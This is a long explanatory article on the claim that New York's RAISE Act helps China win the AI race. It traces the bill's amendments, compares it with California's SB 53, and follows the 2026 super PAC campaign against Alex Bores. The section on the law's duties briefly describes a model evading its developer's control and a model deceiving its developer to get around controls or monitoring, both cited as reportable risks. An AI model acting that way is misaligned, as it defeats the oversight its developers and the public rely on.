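# The claim that New York's RAISE Act "hands the AI race to China"

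## What the RAISE Act requires, and how it changed before it was signed

The Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, is a New York State law on the most capable AI models. It requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety plans, describe the risks of each new model when they release it, and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. Assemblymember Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes, both Democrats from New York City, sponsored it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on December 19, 2025, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027.

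In November 2025, before the bill reached Hochul's desk, a super PAC called Leading the Future said the bill would "open the door for China to win the global race for AI leadership". (A super PAC is a US political group that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates.) The group was referring to the original bill, which banned the release of some models and set penalties of up to $30 million. The law that takes effect in January has neither the ban nor penalties that high, so it matters whether a given version of the claim is about the original bill or the law.

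Both texts apply to frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models. Capability is hard to define in a statute, so legislators use compute, the computing power used to train and run a model, as a stand-in. New York's threshold is more than 10^26 (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) computing operations in training.

### From bill to law

The Assembly version dates from March 5, 2025, according to AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)*, an entry in a database of AI legislation. The Senate version followed on March 27, and the legislative tracker Open States lists two rewrites of it in June. The stricter June 3 draft, which is still on the New York State Senate's website, required every large developer to hire an outside auditor each year and publish the auditor's report. It also barred all developers from retaliating against employees who warned of serious danger. The June 9 version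 dropped both provisions, and the Senate passed it on June 12.

The sponsors based their case on warnings about AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of human control. A New York State Senate press release from before the signing also described China as a country where American models had been used to surveil citizens.

Hochul had until the end of the year to act. Besides signing or vetoing a bill, a New York governor can negotiate "chapter amendments" with the sponsors and legislative leaders, sign the bill, and leave the legislature to enact the agreed changes afterwards, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Hochul did this. In a memorandum that the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine quotes in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill would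 "impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". Another law firm, Davis Polk, reports that she approved the bill on the condition that the legislature pass the agreed changes.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act after large technology firms had spent millions of dollars on lobbying, according to its sponsors in the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025). A week earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order aimed at overriding state AI laws, as Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) noted. Lawyers call it preemption when federal law overrides state law.

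So in December Hochul signed the original bill, together with an agreement to replace it. The replacement was introduced as two identical bills, A9449 in the Assembly and S8828 in the Senate. According to the action list in BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026), the Senate passed S8828 on January 28, 2026, the Assembly substituted it for A9449 on February 25 and passed it on March 11, and Hochul signed it on March 27 as chapter 96 of the year's laws. The new law repealed the original article in full and replaced it with a new one.

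### The original bill and the amended law

The left column below follows the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the bill as it passed in June. The right column follows the text the New York State Legislature enacted in March 2026.

| | Original bill | Amended law |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers that have trained a frontier model and spent over $100 million on compute to train such models | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue in the previous year, counting affiliates |
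| Releasing a dangerous model | Banned if release would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm" | No ban |
| Scale of harm | At least 100 people dead or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, to the attorney general and the state's homeland security division | Within 72 hours, to a new office in the Department of Financial Services |
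| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for a later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for a later violation |
| Start date | 90 days after signing, so March 2026 | January 1, 2027 |

The removal of the release ban is the change that matters most to the China claim. Under the original bill, a developer had to decide before each release whether the risk of critical harm was "unreasonable", which the bill did not define. If the attorney general disagreed, the state could sue for penalties and seek a court order that could have kept the model off the market. The amended law has no such test, and its section on violations provides only for monetary penalties. A developer whose own assessment finds a serious risk may still release the model if it publishes a summary of the finding and follows any limits it has set for itself.

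The switch from compute to revenue moves some companies out of the top tier. A startup with rich investors and few customers could spend $100 million on training long before it earned $500 million a year. It is still a "frontier developer" under the amended law if it has trained, or begun to train, a model above the 10^26 compute threshold. It must then publish a basic report with each model, report incidents within 72 hours and make no misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the attorney general can seek penalties only against large developers. The original bill also covered some models made by distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs, if the compute cost more than $5 million. The amended law has no separate clause for these models.

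A less noticed amendment changed which incidents developers must report. The original list included theft of a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that are needed to run the model), failure of safety controls, and a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested. Developers would have had to report any of these that gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Under the amended law, theft of the weights is reportable only if it results in death or bodily injury. So although critics tie the law to competition with China, a developer would apparently have no duty to tell New York if a foreign government copied an American model and nobody got hurt.

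### The duties that remain

Most of the amended law turns on the term "catastrophic risk". The definition has two parts, one about scale and one about cause. The risk must be foreseeable and material, and the developer's work on a frontier model must contribute materially to harm on the scale in the table, all of it from a single incident. In that incident the model must do at least one of these things:

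- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes information that is already public in much the same form, as well as lawful activity by the federal government. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. Everyday complaints about AI, such as biased hiring software or lost jobs, are also outside the definition.

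A large developer's main duty is to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document on how it manages catastrophic risk. The law lists ten topics for the framework to cover, including the thresholds the developer uses to recognize dangerous capabilities, the safeguards it applies when a model crosses one, its use of outside evaluators, its protection of unreleased model weights, and the risks from using its models internally. The developer, not the state, sets the thresholds and chooses the safeguards. It must review the framework at least once a year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days.

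The legislature found that the major developers already publish such frameworks voluntarily. The act makes breaking those frameworks a violation of state law, subject to penalties.

Developers must also publish a transparency report by the time they release a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Every frontier developer must list the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, restrictions on its use, and a way to contact the company. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, and state how far outside evaluators were involved. A system card, the technical document that developers commonly publish with a new model, satisfies the requirement if it contains the same information. Developers may redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or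 US national security, but they must explain the redaction as far as they safely can and keep the full text for five years. This permission to redact counts against the objection that the law forces companies to publish their secrets for foreign rivals to read.

The 72 hours for an incident report start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe one has. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The only model behavior that must be reported even if it causes no harm is deceiving the developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. The reports are exempt from New York's public records law. The new office may accept compliance with a federal reporting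 rule in place of New York's if the federal rule is at least substantially equivalent. This lets a national standard replace New York's without preemption, but only for incident reports.

Large developers must also send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, every three months or on another agreed schedule. They must file a disclosure statement with the office and pay a share of its running costs. Under the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), the statement must list the company's names and addresses, its contacts, and its major owners, and be renewed every two years. No large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current statement. This is the closest the amended law comes to requiring a license, but the requirement is weak. The disclosure provision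 gives the office no power to refuse a filing because a model is dangerous, and the fine for failing to file is $1,000 a day plus any fees owed.

All of this applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York state". The text exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities and a state-backed computing consortium, Empire AI. It does not exempt foreign companies, so a Chinese developer that offered a large enough model to New Yorkers would have the same duties as an American one.

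### What New York adds to California's law

The companies that the RAISE Act covers are already subject to a very similar law, California's SB 53, which was signed in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. It also requires published frameworks, transparency reports and incident reports, and it has the same $500 million revenue threshold (Davis Polk, 2026). Hochul deliberately brought New York's text close to California's. In *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the law firm Morrison Foerster describes the two laws' frameworks and transparency reports as "identical" and their definition of catastrophic risk as the same.

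New York's framework requirement differs slightly from SB 53's. SB 53 requires a framework to describe how the developer approaches each topic, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each one. The wording could matter because the penalties attach to the developer's own promises, and a vague promise is hard to break. Its effect will depend on what New York's officials accept as detail, which nobody will know before 2027.

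The RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California's SB 53 gives them 15 days. A developer filing in New York would probably have less information, though it could amend the report later. SB 53 is stronger on one point, because it protects whistleblowers and the RAISE Act has had no such protection since the draft of June 3.

The National Law Review singles out New York's dedicated office as a distinguishing feature of the RAISE Act. In California, incident reports go to an existing agency, the Office of Emergency Services. New York's office is now called the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT). It got its first full-time employee only in September 2026, as Spangler (2026) reported for Newsday in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*. On November 10 it opened a registration portal. OpenAI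 and Anthropic are among the companies that must register by January 1, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). A week after the portal opened, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

The law's requirements are also most likely to expand through DIGIT, which can write rules to carry out the act and may consider further reporting and publication requirements, such as follow-up information after an incident. Spangler reported that Hochul said in September that the state could also require safeguards like an AI "kill switch", though the amended law does not require one.

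## August to December 2025: who made the claim, and the first replies

Industry groups and politicians used competition with China as an argument against state AI laws in general before anyone used it against the RAISE Act. In the spring of 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a version of President Trump's tax and spending bill that would have barred states from regulating AI for ten years, but the Senate later removed the moratorium. OpenAI and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had supported it, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported for Fortune in *OpenAI’s president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million*. *Blue State AI Regulations Could Threaten U.S. Competitiveness*, published that July by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, urged Congress and the president to stop state lawmakers from imposing an agenda "that would put the U.S. behind China".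 Executives including Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, also warned that the spread of state laws could hurt American competitiveness with China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Signs Order Seeking to Limit State-Level AI Regulation*.

### Leading the Future and its statement

Leading the Future launched on August 25, 2025, with $100 million, according to SiliconANGLE's *Silicon Valley AI leaders launch $100M Leading the Future super-PAC* (2025). In its launch announcement, reproduced in Georgia CEO's *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership* (2025), the group promised to oppose policies that stifle innovation or "enable China to gain global AI superiority", and the people who support such policies. It planned to start in New York, California, Illinois and Ohio.

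The group's first backers were Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, the investors Ron Conway and Joe Lonsdale, and the AI search company Perplexity. By February 2026 it had raised more than $125 million, according to Axios' *Alex Bores, target of AI super PACs, rolls out AI plan* (2026). The Brockmans gave $12.5 million each, according to Sludge's *AI Super PACs Are Unleashing Millions to Tilt Primaries in Their Favor* (2026). The group was modeled on Fairshake, a cryptocurrency industry super PAC that had helped unseat Senator Sherrod Brown in 2024. Andreessen Horowitz was also among Fairshake's largest donors.

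Two political strategists, Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto, ran the new group. Moffatt heads a Republican-aligned consulting firm. Vlasto, who also speaks for Fairshake, used to work for the Democrats Chuck Schumer and Andrew Cuomo. On November 17 they named Bores as their first target. He had entered the Democratic primary for a Manhattan congressional seat in October.

Moffatt and Vlasto gave their reasons in a statement to CNBC, whose story Newsio also ran as *AI industry-backed super PAC targets New York Democrat*. They described the RAISE Act as typical of a "patchwork" of ill-informed, bureaucratic state laws that would hold back American developers and "open the door for China to win" the AI race. They asked for a single national framework instead, and said bills like this one undermine national security and leave users "exposed to foreign influence and manipulation".

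Moffatt and Vlasto's claim is looser than it may seem, because they were describing a class of state laws, with the RAISE Act as an example, and because to "open the door" for a rival only gives it a chance to win. Someone defending the statement could therefore accept that one New York law would change little and still say that many such laws together would change more.

The statement combines three assertions that need different evidence:

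- **The bill slows American developers.** This depends on how much work its duties add and how often its ban on releasing dangerous models would have delayed or stopped a release.
- **State laws form a patchwork.** This depends on how many states pass such laws and how far the laws differ. California had signed the first one, SB 53, less than two months earlier.
- **China gains as a result.** For this to hold, the American delay has to be long enough to matter in the competition between the two countries, and Chinese developers have to escape a similar delay.

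Proof of a burden or a patchwork of state laws would not settle the claim about China, because a developer could lose some weeks to paperwork in several states without any effect on China's position. Press accounts quote no evidence from Moffatt and Vlasto for any of the three claims. CNBC's story and its longer article of November 24 include no cost estimate from them and no example of a delayed model. The longer article also ran as Newsio's *Here's what's in the RAISE Act* (2025).

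Vlasto continued to invoke China, but in a different way. He told Weigel (2025), in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, that AI would affect jobs, privacy and the protection of children, and asked who should control that process, "The United States or China?" Nearly every American voter, including Bores and the bill's other supporters, would choose the United States. In asking the question, Vlasto assumed the point in dispute, that a safety law in New York would shift some control to China.

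### Opponents who spoke of innovation, not China

The bill's other opponents had mostly argued that New York would lose out. On May 29, while the bill was still in committee, a group of venture capitalists warned the legislature's leaders in a letter that the bill would push AI companies "towards other states and countries" (Empire Report, *New York Investors Raise Concerns with AI Legislation*, 2025). Much of their case was about a requirement for annual outside audits, which the sponsors dropped eleven days later. Ron Conway, who soon became a backer of Leading the Future, signed the letter.

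In June the AI Alliance (2025), which represents developers of open-source AI, told lawmakers that the bill would be a "de facto ban" on releasing large open-source models in New York. Anyone can download and adapt these models, so their developers cannot control how people use them. The alliance feared that developers would leave the state or refuse to let New York companies use their models. The trade association CCIA (2025) asked Hochul for a veto because the bill would hold developers responsible for uses they could not control. The industry group Tech:NYC (2025) said the bill would "squander our state's position as a leader in AI".

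If a company moves from Brooklyn to Texas, New York loses jobs and tax revenue, but the company is still in the United States. The fear that developers would leave New York therefore does little to support the claim about China, unless they would leave the country or slow down wherever they are.

A veto request from NetChoice, another trade association, came closer to the later claim, lacking only a mention of China. Hedger (2025), in *Veto request for New York Senate Bill S6953B*, told Hochul that other countries were adopting "more pragmatic AI governance" and that the bill risked "ceding American leadership", with effects on national security. Hedger also called the bill's standards vague, citing phrases such as "unreasonable risk". This objection was better supported, and Hochul later made much the same complaint.

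Andreessen Horowitz also used the broader argument. When Leading the Future launched, Collin McCune, the firm's head of government affairs, wrote that without the right policies "we risk ceding the future of AI", as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported. He was writing about AI policy in general. The firm worked against the RAISE Act itself largely through others. It joined the startup investor Y Combinator in backing a campaign for a veto, according to Bloomberg Law's *Venture Capitalists Lead Lobbying Against State AI Safety Bills* (2025), and it supported a lobbying coalition called the American Innovators Network.

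The network signed contracts worth more than $250,000 with lobbying firms in New York in 2025 and spent over $100,000 on digital ads, according to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*. Some ads warned that overregulation could destroy thousands of technology jobs in the state. The network's campaign page, American Innovators Network's *Protect New York’s Tech Economy*, discussed startups, a patchwork of rules and businesses leaving New York, but did not mention China. The network argued that the bill's $100 million threshold would eventually catch every startup, because a company's training costs add up over its lifetime. This overstates the bill's reach, because the bill counted only spending on compute for frontier models, which most startups never train.

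A majority of Republican legislators in Albany voted for the bill, according to Bores, while a Republican president was trying to stop the states from passing such laws.

### The executive order of December 11

Trump mentioned China in the same week that Leading the Future did. In a social media post, he asked for one federal standard in place of 50 state regimes and wrote, "If we don't, then China will easily catch us in the AI race." He did not mention New York. His allies tried to add a ban on state AI laws to the annual defense bill. That also failed, and he turned to an executive order.

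Trump signed the executive order on December 11, two days after the legislature sent the RAISE Act to Hochul, according to the dates in Plural Policy's *S 6953* (2025). The order followed months of lobbying by Andreessen Horowitz and by AI companies, led by OpenAI and Google, according to a Bloomberg story in the ABA Journal.

The order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), starts from the premise that the United States is "in a race with adversaries for supremacy". It argues that American companies must be free of "cumbersome regulation" to win, and that 50 sets of state rules make compliance harder, especially for startups. It mentions neither China nor New York, and the only state law it singles out is Colorado's, on algorithmic discrimination. Like Moffatt and Vlasto, Trump gave no estimate of how much state laws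 slow developers or how much a rival gains.

The order told the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states, and the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws within 90 days. It did not cancel any state law, but states with laws on the list could lose some federal broadband money. Two other provisions threatened a law like the RAISE Act more directly. The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard that would override conflicting state ones. The Commerce Department's list was also to include laws that might force developers to disclose information in breach of the First Amendment, an objection Hedger had raised against the RAISE Act in June.

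At the signing, Trump spoke more freely about China, telling reporters there was "only going to be one winner" in AI, according to ClickOrlando's *Trump signs executive order to block state AI regulations* (2025). NewsNation's *Trump signs order to fight state AI laws* (2025) quotes him as calling China "unified because they have one vote", that of President Xi Jinping. *Trump Signs Executive Order To Combat State AI Regulation* (Hendrix, 2025) reports him as saying that American developers likewise needed one source of approval and should not have to go to "California, New York, and various other places".

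Trump's comparison with China fails as an argument against the RAISE Act, because the bill did not require New York's approval for anything. He also undercut the comparison when, right after saying that China had a central source of approval, he added, "I don't think they have any approval. They just go and build", according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs executive order limiting state regulation of AI*. A single Chinese regulator would be a reason for the United States to have one set of rules, but if China has no regulator, the lesson is to have no rules at all, which his executive order did not propose.

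News of Hochul's proposed rewrite of the bill came out on the day she signed it. An unnamed source told Axios that the requirements would also apply to future models from foreign developers such as DeepSeek, a Chinese company (*N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill*, 2025). After the signing, the American Innovators Network thanked her for the changes, but its *AIN Statement on RAISE Act* still objected to the growing patchwork of state rules and called a federal framework essential for "keeping the U.S. ahead globally".

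### The first replies

The sponsors' fullest answer to the charge that their bill would hold back the industry was an opinion article by Bores, *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom*, in Transformer, a news site about AI. He apparently wrote it before Leading the Future's statement, and he discussed the race among AI companies without mentioning China. If one company tests a model for six months and a rival tests for three and launches first, the more careful company loses customers. Next time it also tests for three months, then two, then one. Bores said that developers were already shortening their safety evaluations, and that a legal minimum binding every competitor would remove the penalty for being careful.

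This works only among companies that the minimum covers. The China argument is about a competitor outside it, which could keep cutting tests while American companies maintained theirs. The bill could not regulate a model that a Chinese company used only in China. Bores also did not discuss the delay in his own example. If the law keeps a company at six months of testing when it would have cut to three, the model comes out three months later. That delay may be worthwhile. It is hard to say how long a delay the bill would have caused, since it set no minimum testing period.

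Bores then pointed to New York's cybersecurity rules. The state imposed security requirements on financial institutions in 2017, and its 2019 SHIELD Act extended data security duties to any business that holds New Yorkers' information. Companies had to set up security programs, document them and report breaches, much as the RAISE Act would require of AI developers. Yet "Wall Street did not relocate to Delaware," as Bores put it, and New York is still a financial capital.

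The comparison is a fair answer to the investors and trade groups who predicted that companies would leave. The case against that prediction may be even stronger, because the RAISE Act applies to models used in New York wherever the developer is based, so a company could not escape it by moving its office. But the comparison does not show that development would continue at the same speed. A bank can stay in Manhattan and still release new products more slowly, and Bores offered no figures on that. The cybersecurity duties he described also included nothing like the original bill's ban on releasing a dangerous product, which was the provision most likely to cause a long delay.

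Shortly before the super PAC's announcement, Bores conceded part of the patchwork argument, telling Tech Brew in *New York could be on the verge of a milestone AI safety* (2025) that "if 50 states have 50 different rules forever, that is not good". He wanted a federal law and said he would count it as a failure if the RAISE Act were still the only standard in five or ten years. But he argued that Congress was slow, noting that it passed 27 laws in 2023 while New York passed 774. He said states could try out rules, drop the bad ones and pass the best on to Washington. He and Leading the Future both favored a national standard but disagreed about whether states should wait for one.

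The first responses to the November 17 attack did not address China. Bores pointed to his master's degree in computer science and his years in the industry, and asked for donations. The watchdog group The Tech Oversight Project (2025) called the attacks "a badge of honor". Its director, Sacha Haworth, said that economic growth and the duty to protect people "are not a zero-sum game", which touches on the supposed trade-off between safety and speed.

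A week later Bores cited China in support of the bill. Anthropic had just reported that hackers it believed were sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude model in a largely automated cyberattack. Bores told CNBC that Anthropic had not been required to disclose this, and that the law should require every major developer to do so. On this view, reporting rules help the United States against China because the government learns how a rival is using American models. The point about security is reasonable, but it doesn't settle whether the rules would slow developers down. It is also unclear whether the original bill would have required this particular report, since it covered misuse by a customer only if the misuse fit the bill's list of incidents.

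Gounardes tended to present the bill as an ordinary product safety measure. When the Senate passed it in June, he compared it to requiring seatbelts and airbags in cars and said it would let AI "flourish" (New York State Senate, *Sen. Gounardes’ AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate*, 2025). He and Bores had already answered the proposed ten-year moratorium in a statement on the New York State Legislature's website: "This is not innovation; it's abdication." By October both men were also attacking the lobbying against the bill. Gounardes told Transformer it was the most intense he had seen since his bill on children and social media two years earlier. Bores compared the opponents' methods to those of tobacco and oil companies, and said that California venture capital groups had declined to comment on his drafts and then paid to kill the bill. The lobbying may explain why the China argument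 got so much publicity, but it doesn't show whether the argument is true.

Critics of the executive order also focused on who should make the rules and who would profit. Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union said Congress had twice rejected the policy, and Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the order a "reward to Big Tech", Hendrix reported.

By then, supporters of AI regulation were organizing their own political funding. CNN, in a story carried by KION, reported that two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, had founded Public First, a rival network of super PACs. The network later backed Bores.

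## 2026: how the claim was used in the campaign against Alex Bores

New York's 12th congressional district covers the middle of Manhattan and is so Democratic that the winner of the Democratic primary is almost certain to win the seat. Representative Jerry Nadler was retiring, and about a dozen candidates entered the primary of June 23, 2026. Leading the Future had begun its attack on Bores in November with a warning about China, but the ads it then ran in the district relied on other arguments.

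### The ads

Think Big, the network's arm for Democratic races, released its first ad against Bores in December 2025, the same week as Trump's executive order. The ad warned that laws like the RAISE Act would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation", according to WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026), an NPR story. It also accused Bores of handing AI to state regulators, costing New York jobs and failing to keep people safe. Institute for Family Studies' *Tech moguls close to Trump see the midterms as a path* (2025) quotes the slogan "Wrong on AI. Wrong for Congress."

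None of the passages that reporters quoted mentions China. Think Big repeated the November statement's claims about harm to innovation and a regulatory patchwork, but apparently dropped the claim that China would benefit.

That same week, the network did bring up China in a Texas race. American Mission, its arm for Republican races, ran an ad for Chris Gober, a lawyer seeking a Republican nomination for Congress. Gold (2025) reported in *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* that the ad referred to "promoting American technology investment" in the race to beat China but did not mention AI directly. The audience probably explains the difference, since beating China is a familiar theme in a Republican primary, while Manhattan Democrats might care more about jobs.

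In January, Think Big's second ad switched to a different subject, Bores's past job at Palantir, a data company that has a contract with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). The ad accused him of "enabling ICE" and its deportations. City & State's *Alex Bores vs. AI in NY-12* (2026) reports that Think Big put $326,000 into this ad, after spending nearly $120,000 to air the first. Bores said he had never worked on the ICE contract, and his campaign sent Think Big a cease-and-desist letter. Palantir's co-founder Joe Lonsdale was also a backer of Leading the Future. Vlasto replied that Lonsdale had given to the Republican arm, not to Think Big.

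The last line of attack was about who was paying to support Bores, and the competitor voters heard about was an American company, Anthropic. By June, groups with money from Anthropic were spending millions on his behalf. Leading the Future contended that he alone among the candidates had been bought, and Vlasto said the network had predicted the spending from the start, according to Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi (2026), in *OpenAI’s backers spent $7.6 million to destroy a state legislator*. In a debate in early June, Micah Lasher, another member of the State Assembly, also suggested that Bores would be beholden to the big technology players supporting him, as Fortune (2026) reported. Jack Schlossberg, a member of the Kennedy family, told Bores he was in the middle of "a civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic".

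Nobody appears to have counted how often China came up in the network's ads, texts and mailers. Tech Oversight Project's *AI Super PACs* (2026), an ad library, may be the fullest public collection. The industry critics who run it warn that they cannot catalogue every digital ad. Reporters quoted almost nothing from the texts and mailers, so some of them may have mentioned China, but these were a small part of the campaign. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* (2026), a log of federal filings, shows that about $2 million of the $2.13 million Think Big reported on June 3 went to television and $82,000 went to mail.

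The network still talked about China with reporters. Early in 2026 its spokesman Jesse Hunt said it would back leaders who would help the country "win the race against China", according to NOTUS's *The AI Super PAC Fight That Might Shape the Midterms*. He also criticized "groups who want to open the door for China to dominate artificial intelligence". In November the network had said that a bill would open the door, which could be an unintended effect. Hunt accused people of wanting that result, and NOTUS quotes no evidence from him that anyone did. Bores answered that regulation did not have to slow innovation.

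### The reworded claim of February 2026

In February Bores published an eight-point plan for national AI legislation. It included a federal version of the RAISE Act with independent safety testing, which the amended law does not require. Axios reported that he also wanted the United States to agree on standards with its allies to prevent an AI arms race. This partly answered the China argument, although standards among allies would not bind China.

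Vlasto responded with a slightly rewritten version of the November sentence, in which the law that would "open the door for China" became "the original RAISE Act as Assemblyman Bores proposed it, which was ultimately rejected". His statement appears in NBC News Clone's *The candidate at the center of the brewing midterm AI war*, a repost of an NBC News story.

These words limited Vlasto's China claim to a text that Hochul had already agreed to replace. He did not say that the amended law, which takes effect in January 2027, would help China. Brown and colleagues later wrote that Leading the Future had "acceded to" the modified version. Citing the network's statement against the amended law therefore goes further than Vlasto did in February.

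But Vlasto did not say the amended law was harmless. It is still a state law, and the network still objected to state-by-state rules. He also said that Bores's "ideological agenda threatens American competitiveness", which shifted the charge from the bill to what Bores might do in Congress.

"Ultimately rejected" is also imprecise, because the Assembly had not yet passed the replacement when Vlasto spoke, so the original was still formally the law. He did not say which provisions would have helped China, so it is hard to tell which changes addressed his objection.

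The argument against a patchwork of state laws also works poorly against Bores's new plan, because the network said it wanted a federal law. To oppose the plan, it would have to argue that strict national rules slow American developers, rather than that there are too many sets of rules. Bores told NBC that the network's leaders "don't want a national standard" and used the idea only to override the states. Leading the Future denied this in a June statement to The New Republic for *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount*, saying that "any claim that we oppose regulation is flat wrong."

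### The money on both sides

Bores (2026) wrote in *Silicon Valley Is Spending $10 Million Against My Campaign* that Leading the Future had pledged at least $10 million to stop him. In mid-February, Think Big (2026) reported to the Federal Election Commission that it had spent $1.2 million against him so far that year, and by June 11 it was reporting $6.6 million. The final figure was $8.2 million, somewhat less than the pledge, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, which tracks the network's spending.

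Most of the money for Bores came later. Jobs and Democracy, the Democratic arm of the Public First network, began with $450,000 in February, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026). It had spent $3.9 million by June 9, according to Jobs and Democracy PAC's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026), and $10.8 million by June 22, the day before the vote, according to the log of federal filings. It overtook Think Big only in the last week, which is one reason articles from early and late June give such different impressions of who was outspending whom.

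Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, the nonprofit that funds Jobs and Democracy. Brad Carson, who runs Public First, said it had already raised $30 million elsewhere. Two other super PACs supported Bores. You Can Push Back belonged to Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire and Anthropic investor, and spent $3.3 million. Dream NYC started with a large donation from an Anthropic employee (Nguyen, 2026, *Why corporate AI super PACs spent $27 million on a local election*).

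Press totals for the race run from about $18 million to $29 million, mainly because they count different groups on different dates:

| Total | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Over $17.6 million | $7.6 million against Bores and over $10 million for him, a week before the vote | Brown and colleagues |
| $18.9 million | Think Big and Jobs and Democracy only, on June 22 | Log of federal filings |
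| Over $23 million | Groups linked to OpenAI or Anthropic, on both sides | WYSU |
| About $27.6 million | $8.15 million from Think Big and $19.4 million from all the tech-funded groups for Bores, on June 23 | Nguyen |
| Over $29 million | All AI and tech groups, on both sides | WYSU |

Leading the Future told The New Republic that five super PACs had spent $21 million for Bores. Adding its own $8 million gives $29 million, which matches the largest total. WYSU's narrower total implies that groups linked to Anthropic spent about $15 million. On election night Bores said his opponents had spent "over $10 million", which is closer to the amount they pledged than to the amount in their filings.

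Anthropic gave money as a company. On the other side, Greg Brockman and his wife gave their own money, and the founders of Andreessen Horowitz gave twice as much as the couple did. The common description of the race as a fight between OpenAI and Anthropic is therefore also inexact.

### The result of June 23

Lasher won with 39% of the vote. Bores came second and Schlossberg a distant third (Rogelberg, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*). Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, but the network had not targeted him. In his victory speech he told the two AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you." He promised to pursue much the same AI regulation as Bores, and won the seat in November.

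A vote for Lasher over Bores was therefore not a vote against the law. A week earlier, Carson had said that he wanted Bores to win but considered Lasher "very good on AI issues too". If Leading the Future's main concern had been that supporters of the RAISE Act would help China, it would have had reason to oppose both men. Adam Kovacevich, who heads the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that the spending was partly a signal to other politicians that anyone who leads a push for regulation without the industry's input becomes a target. That would explain why the network singled out the bill's author, but it has no bearing on whether the claim about China is true.

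Voters also had other things to consider. Former mayor Michael Bloomberg gave $10 million in support of Lasher. Nguyen cites an informal canvass by The New Yorker in which residents were just as concerned about the cost of living, Israel, Trump and the direction of the Democratic Party. In a national Blue Rose Research survey of more than 6,000 people, AI ranked 29th of 39 issues, although it had risen faster than any other. The network's known ads in the district did not mention China, so most voters had little occasion to judge the claim.

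It is just as hard to credit the attack ads with Bores's strong finish. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, said that Bores had been polling in single digits before the network stepped in and that the backlash had brought him within a few thousand votes of winning, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). The attacks did make Bores better known, but his allies also spent some $20 million promoting him, and it is impossible to tell from the result how much each helped.

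Opinion polls are more useful than the primary here, because at least one asked about safety and speed together. Gold reported that in a 2025 Gallup poll, 80% of US adults wanted the government to keep AI safety and data security rules even if that meant slower progress. Those respondents accepted, for the sake of the question, that rules slow development, so proof that the RAISE Act caused some delay would not by itself turn them against it.

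But the question as Gold reports it did not mention China. A person might accept slower progress in general and still object if the delay let a rival government take the lead. A poll also cannot show whether the law would cause a delay or whether China would gain from one. The same limits apply to a June 2025 poll, cited by The New Republic, in which 84% of New Yorkers supported the RAISE Act itself.

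### What each side said afterwards

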